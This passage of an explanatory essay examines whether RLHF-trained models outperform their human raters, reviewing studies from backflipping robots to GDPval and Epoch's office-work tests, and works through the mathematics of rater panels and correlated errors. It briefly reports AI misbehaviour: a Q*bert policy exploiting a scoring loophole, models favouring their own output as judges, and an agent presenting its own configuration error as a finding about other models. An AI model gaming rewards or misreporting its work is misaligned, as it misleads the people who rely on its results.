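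### How to measure the gap on a given task

The gap varies so much between tasks that developers who rely on it would do well to measure it on their own tasks. None of the studies above measures it fully. Sun and colleagues come closest, but they scored solving and grading on scales that can't be compared. A sound test could run as follows.

1. Choose tasks with a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion, such as hidden software tests, a biopsy result or a planted error. For a joke or a poem, where opinion is the standard, use the reactions of a separate audience.
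2. Have the same people do both jobs. Each person writes answers to a random half of the tasks and chooses among four answers to each of the others, so that nobody judges a task they have already attempted.
3. Allow the same time for writing one answer as for reading four and choosing, and record how much of it people use. Without a common limit, a difference in effort can pass for a difference in ability.
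4. Score both jobs by the quality of the answer that the person hands in, whether they wrote it or chose it. This avoids comparing a percentage of problems solved with a percentage of solutions correctly graded.
5. Work out what a random choice and a perfect choice among the same four answers would have scored.
6. Run the test once with answers that other participants wrote and once with answers from the current policy. Include some with important omissions and some in which the writer tried to hide a flaw, and report these separately.

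The fifth step matters because an unskilled judge can score well when the candidates are good. Suppose people have half an hour for each programming task, and 40% of the programs they write pass the hidden tests. When they choose among four programs written by other participants, their choice passes 55% of the time. Choosing at random would score 40%, and choosing perfectly would score 70%. The judges therefore beat random choice by 15 points, half of the possible 30.

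When participants choose among the policy's programs, their pick passes 63% of the time, and the gap over their own writing grows to 23 points. A random choice would pass 60% of the time and a perfect one 75%, so the participants' judgement adds only 3 points out of a possible 15. The other 20 points of the gap come from the policy, which already writes better programs than the participants do. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that human judgement had become more valuable, when it now adds very little. The test therefore needs to be repeated as the policy improves.

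## Comparing trained models with human demonstrators

Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups trained models on people's judgements and then compared the results with work by people. The early experiments used simulated robots and video games, where a score measures the model's performance independently of the raters. The later ones used summaries, answers and conversations, where the raters' opinion was usually the only measure. The models mostly did better than the people, some of whom were professional writers and others Reddit users who didn't know their writing would be compared with a model's.

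### Simulated robots and video games

The best-known early result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it, so raters kept seeing new behaviour. The researchers taught the robot to flip backwards, land upright and repeat by answering 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

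The people giving feedback could recognise a good backflip, but could hardly have demonstrated one by working the robot's joints, and had no obvious formula for rewarding one. The robot therefore did something they could not. But there was no human performance to compare it with, and the researchers judged its success by watching the videos.

Most of the other tasks had a true reward, such as a game score, which the researchers hid from the model during training and used only to measure the result. Contractors supplied the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Their feedback usually worked about as well as artificial feedback computed from the true reward, or slightly worse, but on two tasks human feedback did better than the true reward. A four-legged robot learned to walk better from the contractors' feedback than from the artificial feedback, apparently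 because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, a model trained on human comparisons outscored one trained on the score itself with the same family of algorithms. An untrained model steering at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

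Training on human judgement can thus work better than training on the true objective, even when the model is evaluated on that objective. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because each human-feedback result came from a single training run, and a different algorithm trained on the Enduro score did about as well as the model trained on human feedback. In another game, Q*bert, the model trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Christiano and colleagues also didn't compare their models with human players.

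*Deep TAMER* (2017) compared trained agents with their human trainers on the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen minutes by giving feedback as they watched it play. Six of the nine agents scored higher than their trainers. On average, the agents passed the trainers' score after seven minutes, and after fifteen they passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study.

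The trainers were a weak baseline because their scores came from two games that also introduced them to Bowling. The tester was a stronger baseline, but was only one person. It is also somewhat unclear what the trainers contributed, because they tended to wait until the pins had fallen before reacting and so were partly reporting a result that anyone could count. But algorithms that learned from the game's score alone had learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes, and in earlier work they had failed even after 50 million steps or more. This is probably because points arrive too rarely to guide learning, whereas the trainers gave feedback about once a second.

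*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) tested whether a model can learn to do well from examples that are all poor. Its algorithm, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a reward model to reproduce the ranking. It then trains a policy against the reward model, as in RLHF. Suppose three games of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, score 5, 15 and 30 points. A reward model might rank them correctly by counting broken bricks. A policy trained against it would earn more reward for each additional brick it breaks, so it can learn to score more than 30 points.

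In the main experiment, partly trained game-playing programs produced the demonstrations, which were ranked by game score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. On Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. An imitation algorithm given the same demonstrations scored below their average in all eight games, which fits the premise that imitation doesn't enable a model to outperform its demonstrator.

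People took part in two smaller experiments. In one, T-REX learned from novice human players' games, ranked by score, and beat the best human game in three of five cases. In the other, crowd workers watched videos of the programs' games in pairs and chose the better game in each pair. Brown and colleagues collected six opinions per pair and used the most common, which agreed with the true score 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Brown and colleagues did not report the version closest to RLHF, in which people both play and judge.

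The crowd workers had only judged poor play, so they had seen nothing like the policy's best games. A reward model can extend a trend beyond its data, but not reliably. In Pong, it gave higher rewards to long games with close scores. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 and the best demonstration scored 800, but the reward model tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found by chance that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

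### Summaries, answers and conversations

Researchers usually have no score for text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary. These summaries were both the demonstrations that models imitated and the human baseline. The researchers hired raters at an hourly wage, trained them to apply a rubric, and dismissed those who did worst.

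Raters preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time. The model had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the figure to about 65%. As the argument predicts, a smaller RLHF model also outperformed the posters, winning 61% of its comparisons, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated them won 43%.

However, the posters' task differed from the model's. They wrote for people who could also read the whole post, while the raters judged how well a summary would serve someone who could read nothing else. For example, one poster who wanted tips for a first date at the beach left out of his summary that the couple would cycle there, but the RLHF model included it. This made the model's summary better under the raters' rubric, which the poster had not seen. When raters scored separate qualities, the RLHF models gained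 most on coverage of the important information, which posters had little reason to repeat because it was already in their posts.

Human-written text can be easy to outperform, even when professionals wrote it. On a standard collection of news articles, the same raters preferred the first three sentences of each article to the human-written summary that came with it, so a program that only copied those sentences would have outperformed the human writers. Stiennon and colleagues checked the raters' preference by hand and generally agreed with it.

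The comparison between RLHF and imitation was also uneven, because the RLHF models learned from trained raters and the imitation models learned from Reddit users who wrote as they pleased. Stiennon and colleagues had used thousands of hours of raters' time on comparisons and couldn't also collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Training the imitation models on careful writers' work might have narrowed the gap.

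*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a better-matched baseline. OpenAI paid people to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through a text-only browser, and trained a model to imitate them using the same browser. The model then wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked one. Raters preferred that answer to a demonstrator's 56% of the time and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

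The demonstrators had the same task and tools as the model, but the Reddit users did not, so the 13-point difference gives an estimate of how much better a model looks against a casual baseline. The estimate is rough because the Reddit comparison also used simpler instructions and answers without citations. The 56% is also modest given that each of the model's answers was chosen from 64 attempts. If the model had written as well as the demonstrators on average, and the reward model had agreed perfectly with a consistent judge, the best of 64 answers would have beaten a single new one in 64 out of 65 comparisons.

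In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared an RLHF model with professional writers. Anthropic hired the writers through a freelancing site to write an assistant's replies in conversations. Crowd workers preferred the model's replies to the writers' 57% of the time, which is close to the *WebGPT* result and well below the figure for Reddit summaries.

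The broadest claim comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of models from Meta. Many of the researchers had begun the project preferring imitation data. They came to think that a model trained by imitation can write no better than the best annotators, whereas RLHF lets it write in ways that even those annotators would not have tried. They concluded that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models, as seen when the models surpass human annotators on certain tasks. But the two studies they cited for this tested ChatGPT, one on sorting short texts into categories and the other on explaining why a post is hateful. Neither compared a model's writing with that of the people who had trained it.

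### The baseline objection

The main objection to these results, raised by Cunningham, is that the raters of the Reddit summaries had explicit rubrics, but as far as he could tell, nobody had given the writers an incentive to meet them. Writers who didn't know how their summaries would be judged may be better at summarizing even if they lost the comparison. Cunningham has the same doubt about a later study by Lee and colleagues (2023), in which RLHF summaries beat human ones in 80% of comparisons.

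| Experiment | Human baseline | What they were trying to do | What decided the winner | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep TAMER* | Nine trainers, two games each | Bowl well in an unfamiliar game | Game score | Six of nine agents beat their trainer |
| Brown and colleagues | Novice players | Score points | Game score | Beat the best human game in three cases of five |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users | Sum up a post for people reading it | Trained raters | About 70%, or 65% after correcting for length |
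| *WebGPT* | Paid demonstrators | Answer a question with the model's browser | Paid raters | 56% |
| Bai and colleagues | Freelance writers | Write good replies | Crowd workers | 57% |

The choice of judges can also favor the model. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the raters who picked the winner came from the same trained group as those whose choices had taught the model. The model had therefore learned the judges' tastes from tens of thousands of choices, an advantage the human writers lacked. If raters tend to like long or polite answers, the model would have learned to write them.

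A small improvement by the human writers could remove most of the model's lead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.85 points on the reward scale wins 70% of comparisons. If the writers could gain 0.6 points by reading the rubric and seeing a few examples of what raters like, the model's lead would shrink to 0.25 points and it would win 56% of the time. These numbers are invented, but better instructions could plausibly have that much effect on people who had received none.

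The objection applies least to results measured by game score, because a trainer's taste can't change a bowling score and players know without a rubric that more points are better. These experiments show that a model trained on human judgement can outperform the people who judged it, at least when those people are beginners. The only evidence of this for experts comes from one professional tester at one game. Quick, steady control also matters in video games, which may give a machine an advantage it would lack in writing.

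The objection to the judges matters less for poems and jokes, where readers' opinion is the standard. A fair comparison would still give the human writers the same information as the model. When an answer can be factually wrong, a 57% win rate doesn't show whether the model or the human writers made more mistakes.

### Experts as the baseline, 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used much stronger human baselines. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations and criteria from 262 physicians for what a reply should include or avoid. An AI model grades each reply against these criteria. The researchers also asked physicians to write ideal replies, some from scratch and some by improving on replies from AI models.

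Physicians who wrote replies from scratch scored well below the models. That comparison may understate physicians' ability, because they rarely write long replies to strangers and hadn't seen the scoring criteria. Having physicians edit the models' replies is a fairer test, since they can keep whatever the model got right. Physicians improved replies from September 2024 models but, on average, did not improve those from April 2025 models.

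The newer replies still left out a lot, since the best model in the paper earned 60% of the available points. The physicians who wrote the criteria had thought of things that an individual physician, reading a fluent reply, did not add. By this measure, the models had reached roughly the point where one expert couldn't improve their replies but a group of experts could still find fault with them. The argument relies on this gap between a single judge and a panel, although a missing item is also harder to notice than a wrong one.

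OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers a broader range of work. Professionals from many industries produced documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other work typical of their jobs, and models attempted the same tasks. Other professionals in the same field compared the results without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for the newer GPT-5.2.

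Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that matched the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons end in a tie, two equally good competitors each win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. GPT-5.2 scores well above that, but it was compared with one professional per task, so the result concerns the typical expert, not the best one or a panel.

The professionals who judged *GDPval* could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting, and judges who value a tidy document may give more credit for this than a client who needs the figures to be right. Justified Posteriors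 notes that the judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so many verdicts would have gone the other way with a different judge.

Expert judging is slow and expensive, and later users of the tasks have replaced the experts with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model to compare AI work with the experts' work, and checked its verdicts against those of two other AI judges. Pairs of AI judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time, about as often as the human experts agreed with each other, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias toward AI work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in November 2026 that models tended to rank their own output above better work by people.

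For creative writing, the outcome depends heavily on the reader. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had AI models and writers from leading creative-writing programmes write short passages in the style of award-winning authors. When the models were only prompted, expert readers who didn't know the source strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers were divided. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. After that, experts preferred its passages to the human ones.

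That last stage of training was imitation, not RLHF. The model had already been trained on human preferences, but the experts still disliked its prose until it had learned to imitate better writers. So the choice of demonstrators may matter more than whether an imitator can surpass them. A model that imitates great novelists can fall well short of them and still write better than most people with a writing degree.

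Paid freelance projects provide a human baseline with a clear incentive, because a client had to accept the work. The Remote Labor Index uses such projects to compare AI work with what the freelancer delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. In the first results, from 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Scale AI, a data company that helped create the test, found that 45.6% of failed submissions were not good enough and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Those agents are now over a year old, but the result suggests that a win rate on shorter, well-specified tasks is weak evidence of performance on whole projects.

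In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if an employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

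Some of the faults were errors of judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rater who read only the write-up might well have liked it.

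*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The best average had risen 17 points in under a month.

Epoch's staff meet these standards every day in their paid jobs, which largely answers the complaint about incentives. But Epoch wrote the standards and did the grading, so the result is still the judges' opinion. Before publishing the October results, it also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will continue to show that models fall short.

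### What the results say about RLHF

None of the recent results can be attributed to RLHF alone, because developers now train models on several signals, including human demonstrations, human comparisons, judgments from other AI models, and verifiable rewards. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. It also reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model met only 65% of Epoch's requirements for everyday office work. This gap would be consistent with verifiable rewards having driven most of the recent progress, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish that.

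No experiment described here combines a strong human baseline with a controlled test of RLHF. The older experiments were better controlled. Stiennon and colleagues started from the same pretrained models and trained some only by imitation and others with human comparisons as well, so they could attribute the difference in performance to the extra training. But their human baseline was poor. The recent studies use strong baselines, but their designs make it impossible to isolate the contribution of human feedback.

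### A checklist for a fair test

Such an experiment is feasible, if expensive. It would need to meet the following conditions.

1. People and models get the same brief. This includes the rubric, the time limit, the tools, and some examples of what judges have liked in the past. People earn a bonus for winning, so that a careless answer costs them something.
2. The judges took no part in training the model and don't know which answer is whose. Each judge also guesses which answer came from the model. If the model does much better or worse when judges guess correctly, the blinding has failed.
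3. As in the test of judging against producing, something other than the judges' opinion measures the outcome. For a summary, other people could read it without the original and answer factual questions about the original. The judges' preferences are still worth recording, because a model that wins with judges and loses on the independent measure has learned to please them.
4. The model faces the average person, the best person and a panel in separate comparisons. For the panel, several people write answers and then vote for one of them, with the model's answer kept out of the vote.
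5. A second copy of the model goes through the same training without the human comparisons. Only the difference between the two copies can be credited to RLHF.

If 20 equally good writers each complete 50 tasks, one of them will come out on top by luck, typically about a quarter of a standard deviation above the group's true average. Researchers should therefore choose the best writer on one set of tasks and compare that person with the model on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't inflate the score the model has to beat.

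## Calculating what many raters add to one

Combining raters' verdicts removes only the mistakes that differ from rater to rater. The gain from using a panel depends at least as much on the correlation between raters' errors as on the number of raters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority of voters will be right. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem. Every voter picks one of two options, only one of which is correct. All voters have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. They also vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-sized panel becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

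RLHF raters rarely hold a vote, because the reward model does the pooling, but voting is the simplest way to see what pooling can do. If each of n raters is right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three of them are right with probability 30.9%, four with probability 36.0%, and all five with probability 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. With eleven such raters, it is right 92% of the time.

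By the same formula, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of eleven 25%. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers found a deliberately hidden flaw in a summary just 27% of the time. If five of them had searched independently and voted, a majority would have found the flaw only 13% of the time. But at least one of the five would have found it 79% of the time, and could have shown it to the others. When mistakes are hard to spot but easy to confirm, raters can therefore do far better by discussing what they find than by only voting.

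Condorcet's assumption that raters are equally accurate is much easier to drop than his assumption that they are independent. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) cites a later proof that the probability of a correct majority vote still approaches 1 as the panel grows, if the members' average accuracy is above one half.

### Galton's ox and the value of disagreement

Raters who give scores can average them instead of voting. The classic example is a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth, where nearly 800 people guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The statistician Francis Galton analysed their tickets in 1907 and found the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, cite this as one of the earliest demonstrations that a group can outperform individuals.

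An identity, sometimes called the diversity prediction theorem, gives the exact benefit of averaging. Let a be the true value, h_i the answer of person i, and h̄ the average answer. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the person's answer to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

h_i − a = (h_i − h̄) + (h̄ − a)

Squaring both sides gives

(h_i − a)² = (h_i − h̄)² + 2(h_i − h̄)(h̄ − a) + (h̄ − a)²

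Now average over all n people. The middle term disappears, because the distances from the average answer add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(h̄ − a)² = (1/n) · Σ (h_i − a)² − (1/n) · Σ (h_i − h̄)²

The squared error of the crowd's average answer equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the answers. Anna's answer was too high by 1 and Ben's was too low by 5, so their average squared error was (1 + 25) / 2 = 13. Each answer was 3 away from their average, so the variance was 9 and the crowd's squared error was 13 − 9 = 4.

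Since a variance is never negative, the averaged answer is never worse than the average person by this measure. Voting has no such guarantee, as the example of raters who were right 40% of the time shows. More disagreement doesn't always help, because it can come with worse individual answers. If a third person joins Anna and Ben with an answer that is too high by 31, the variance rises from 9 to 248, but the average individual squared error rises from 13 to 329, so the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 81.

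### Raters who make the same mistakes

Suppose that each rater's error averages zero over many questions and has variance s², and that any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. (In the calculation of what a judge gains by choosing, ρ stood for something else, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality.) The variance of a sum of n errors has n terms of s², one per rater, and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

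variance = (n·s² + n(n − 1)·ρs²) / n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise only the second part shrinks, and the variance never falls below ρs². To express this as an effective number of raters, find the number m of independent raters whose average would be equally accurate. Setting s²/m equal to the variance above gives

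m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine raters whose errors correlate at 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent raters (m = 9/4.52 = 1.99). As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such raters would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 raters | 9 raters | 100 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
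| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlated errors limit how much a panel of raters can improve training. If one rater's scores correlate 0.5 with true quality, the answer they score highest out of 16 will on average be 0.88 standard deviations better than the average answer, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. Averaging the scores of nine such raters raises the gain to 1.53 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.12 if their errors correlate at 0.44. Adding more raters with equally correlated errors would never raise it above 1.16.

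Correlation between raters can harm votes even more than averages. Karge examines a model in which each rater copies the verdict of one opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the raters, the correlation between their verdicts is π², so a correlation of 0.44 means that raters copy the leader about two times in three. For paid raters, the "leader" could be a passage in the company's instructions. If everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent raters would be right 90% of the time, but with this much copying it would be right only 71% of the time.

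A larger panel doesn't help, because each rater is right only 23% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority almost always follows the leader. If raters are right 70% of the time, the accuracy of large panels approaches 100% only when π is below 2/7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Above that, it approaches the leader's 70%.

Other patterns of correlation do less harm. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example in which all three advisers are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all are wrong on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their errors correlate at about 0.52. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78% for independent advisers, because two advisers are never wrong when the third is right.

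### A bias that everyone shares

So far the raters' errors have averaged zero. Now add the same bias b to every rater's answer. The panel's mean squared error becomes

b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The first term doesn't depend on the number of raters, n, so adding raters can't remove the bias. If b = 2, s² = 9 and the remaining errors are independent, one rater has a mean squared error of 13, a panel of nine has 5, and a panel of 900 has 4.01. The correlation ρ doesn't reveal the bias either, because it measures only how errors vary around their average, so a panel can pass every test of independence while its members share the same bias.

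Asking raters to compare two answers cancels any bias that adds the same amount to both, but not a bias towards longer or more confident answers, which favours one side of the comparison.

When raters vote, their shared errors come from questions that mislead most people. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four questions in five, and 40% of the time on the fifth. One rater's average accuracy is then 80%. A majority vote of five raters is right 86% of the time, but with eleven raters accuracy drops to 85%. With a very large panel it falls back to 80%, because the panel gets all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong. Applying Condorcet's formula to the 80% average would give 94% for five raters and 99% for eleven.

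The raters on a panel can agree with one another even when their average scores are nearly unrelated to another panel's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares three experts with five crowdworkers who scored the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries. On average, each crowdworker's scores correlated about 0.62 with the mean of the other four, so the crowd was measuring something consistently. But the crowd's mean scores correlated at most 0.07 with the experts'. The crowd's scores also contained no detectable information about which of 16 systems had written a summary, which is the sort of difference a reward model needs to learn.

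More crowdworkers of the same kind would have made the crowd's average steadier without bringing it closer to the experts'. Narayanan doesn't establish which panel was right. The experts had seen each other's scores before their final round, so some of their agreement may come from copying.

### Nine language models with two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.44 in panels of language models, not people. Developers use such panels as a cheap substitute for human raters, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

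Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections, for which earlier researchers had gathered 100 human answers per question. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. The models also judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, which has fixed correct choices and is the closest of the four to a rater's job in RLHF.

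Kohli recorded which questions each model got wrong, then calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of models. He used the average correlation, ρ, and the number of models, n, to calculate the number of effective votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). To measure the effect of the lost independence, he also simulated panels in which each model kept its own pattern of mistakes across three levels of question difficulty but voted independently.

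| Questions | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and did worse than it on three of the four collections. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would have been expected if they had voted independently. Five models already supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes, and for six of the models, removing that model alone made the panel more accurate.

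Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli also tried giving better models more weight and estimating each model's typical mistakes. The methods that consistently helped closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

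Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. On the 51 MNLI questions that every model got wrong, about 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's answer. But RewardBench has fixed answers, and the correlation was highest there, so ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median of several models' scores and found none that was clearly more accurate than its best member. Combining models worked better in forecasting. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models estimate the probability of real events, learned how to weight them from 160 older questions, and tested the weights on 94 newer ones. The weighted combination beat every individual model, the plain average, and the median. But learning the weights required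 past questions with known outcomes, which a rater of essays doesn't have.

### How much people's errors correlate

Kohli also estimated the effective votes of human panels by drawing ten answers per question from the 100 that people had given. Ten people's answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, far below those of the models. But the human majority defined the correct answer, so an error that most people shared counted as correct, and the estimate is therefore weak evidence about how often people share errors.

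*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding people to a panel brought its average much closer to that of the whole group, while adding models helped only modestly. The result has the same limitation, because the whole group could still have been wrong.

A better test needs a standard that the raters didn't set. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked people to date 40 historical events. When participants had no special instructions, the correlation between two people's errors was 0.16. One person was off by 186 years on average, a panel of five by 110, a panel of 20 by 85, and a panel of 48 by 79. Keck and Tang also collected forecasts of World Cup football matches and scored them against betting odds. The correlation between two people's errors there was 0.90, and a panel of 31 was off by 15.7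 percentage points, only slightly less than a single person's 17.8.

Keck and Tang lowered the correlation by telling some participants to answer within seconds by intuition and others to reason carefully. The correlation between an intuitive and a careful judge was about zero for dates and 0.41 for football. For dates, a panel of 48, half intuitive and half careful, was off by 52 years instead of 79. A mixed football panel of 31 was off by 10.5 points instead of 15.7. Neither kind of judge was much better alone, so the gain came from combining them.

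People also share errors in more specialised work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of human decisions on skin cancer, fake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. In all six, people agreed with each other more than their accuracy alone would predict. In five, they agreed more with each other than with a machine doing the same task, which suggests that a machine's errors may be more independent of a panel's than another person's would be.

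These correlations range from near zero to 0.90, and none comes from people comparing chatbot answers. A developer who wants to know how much a panel adds would have to measure the panel's errors on questions with known answers, ideally separating easy factual mistakes from subtle ones.

### What agreement and disagreement show

Measuring agreement alone takes less work, but the result is easy to misread. Sasahara and colleagues point out that even ideal panels often disagree. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side in 61% of cases.

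The confidence a majority vote deserves depends on its margin. If raters are independent and equally accurate, with accuracy p, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the winning margin. For example, the majority of 14 raters with 70% accuracy has a 94% chance of being right before they vote. If they then split 8–6, the chance falls to 84%, the same as after a 3–1 vote. A unanimous vote of five such raters would be right 99% of the time.

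Shared errors undermine this arithmetic most when all the raters agree. Fourteen independent raters with 70% accuracy would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated raters with correlated errors, all fourteen were wrong once in 2,000 questions at a moderate correlation and once in 66 at a high one. Kohli found the same effect in real models, where the nine judges all agreed on 319 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A developer who trains only on unanimous comparisons will therefore remove many individual mistakes but keep those that all the raters made.

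Too little disagreement among raters can be a sign that they share errors. In the same simulations, the highly correlated panels had at least two raters on each side on 63% of questions, compared with the 95% expected from independent raters. But easy questions and large differences in ability also produce agreement, so a developer has to account for both before attributing the agreement to shared errors.

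### When a panel beats its best member

A panel's majority vote can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. Suppose three raters vote independently. If they are right 75%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 80.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, less often than the best rater alone.

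The difference comes from cases in which the two weaker raters outvote the best one. Let the best rater's accuracy be b and the others' accuracy be p. The weaker pair correctly overrules the best rater with probability (1 − b)p², and wrongly does so with probability b(1 − p)². The panel therefore beats its best member when

(p/(1 − p))² > b/(1 − b)

Adding two raters with 70% accuracy to a third and taking the majority vote gives better accuracy than the third rater alone if the third is at most 84% accurate, assuming the raters' errors are independent. If the two added raters are 60% accurate, the limit is 69%.

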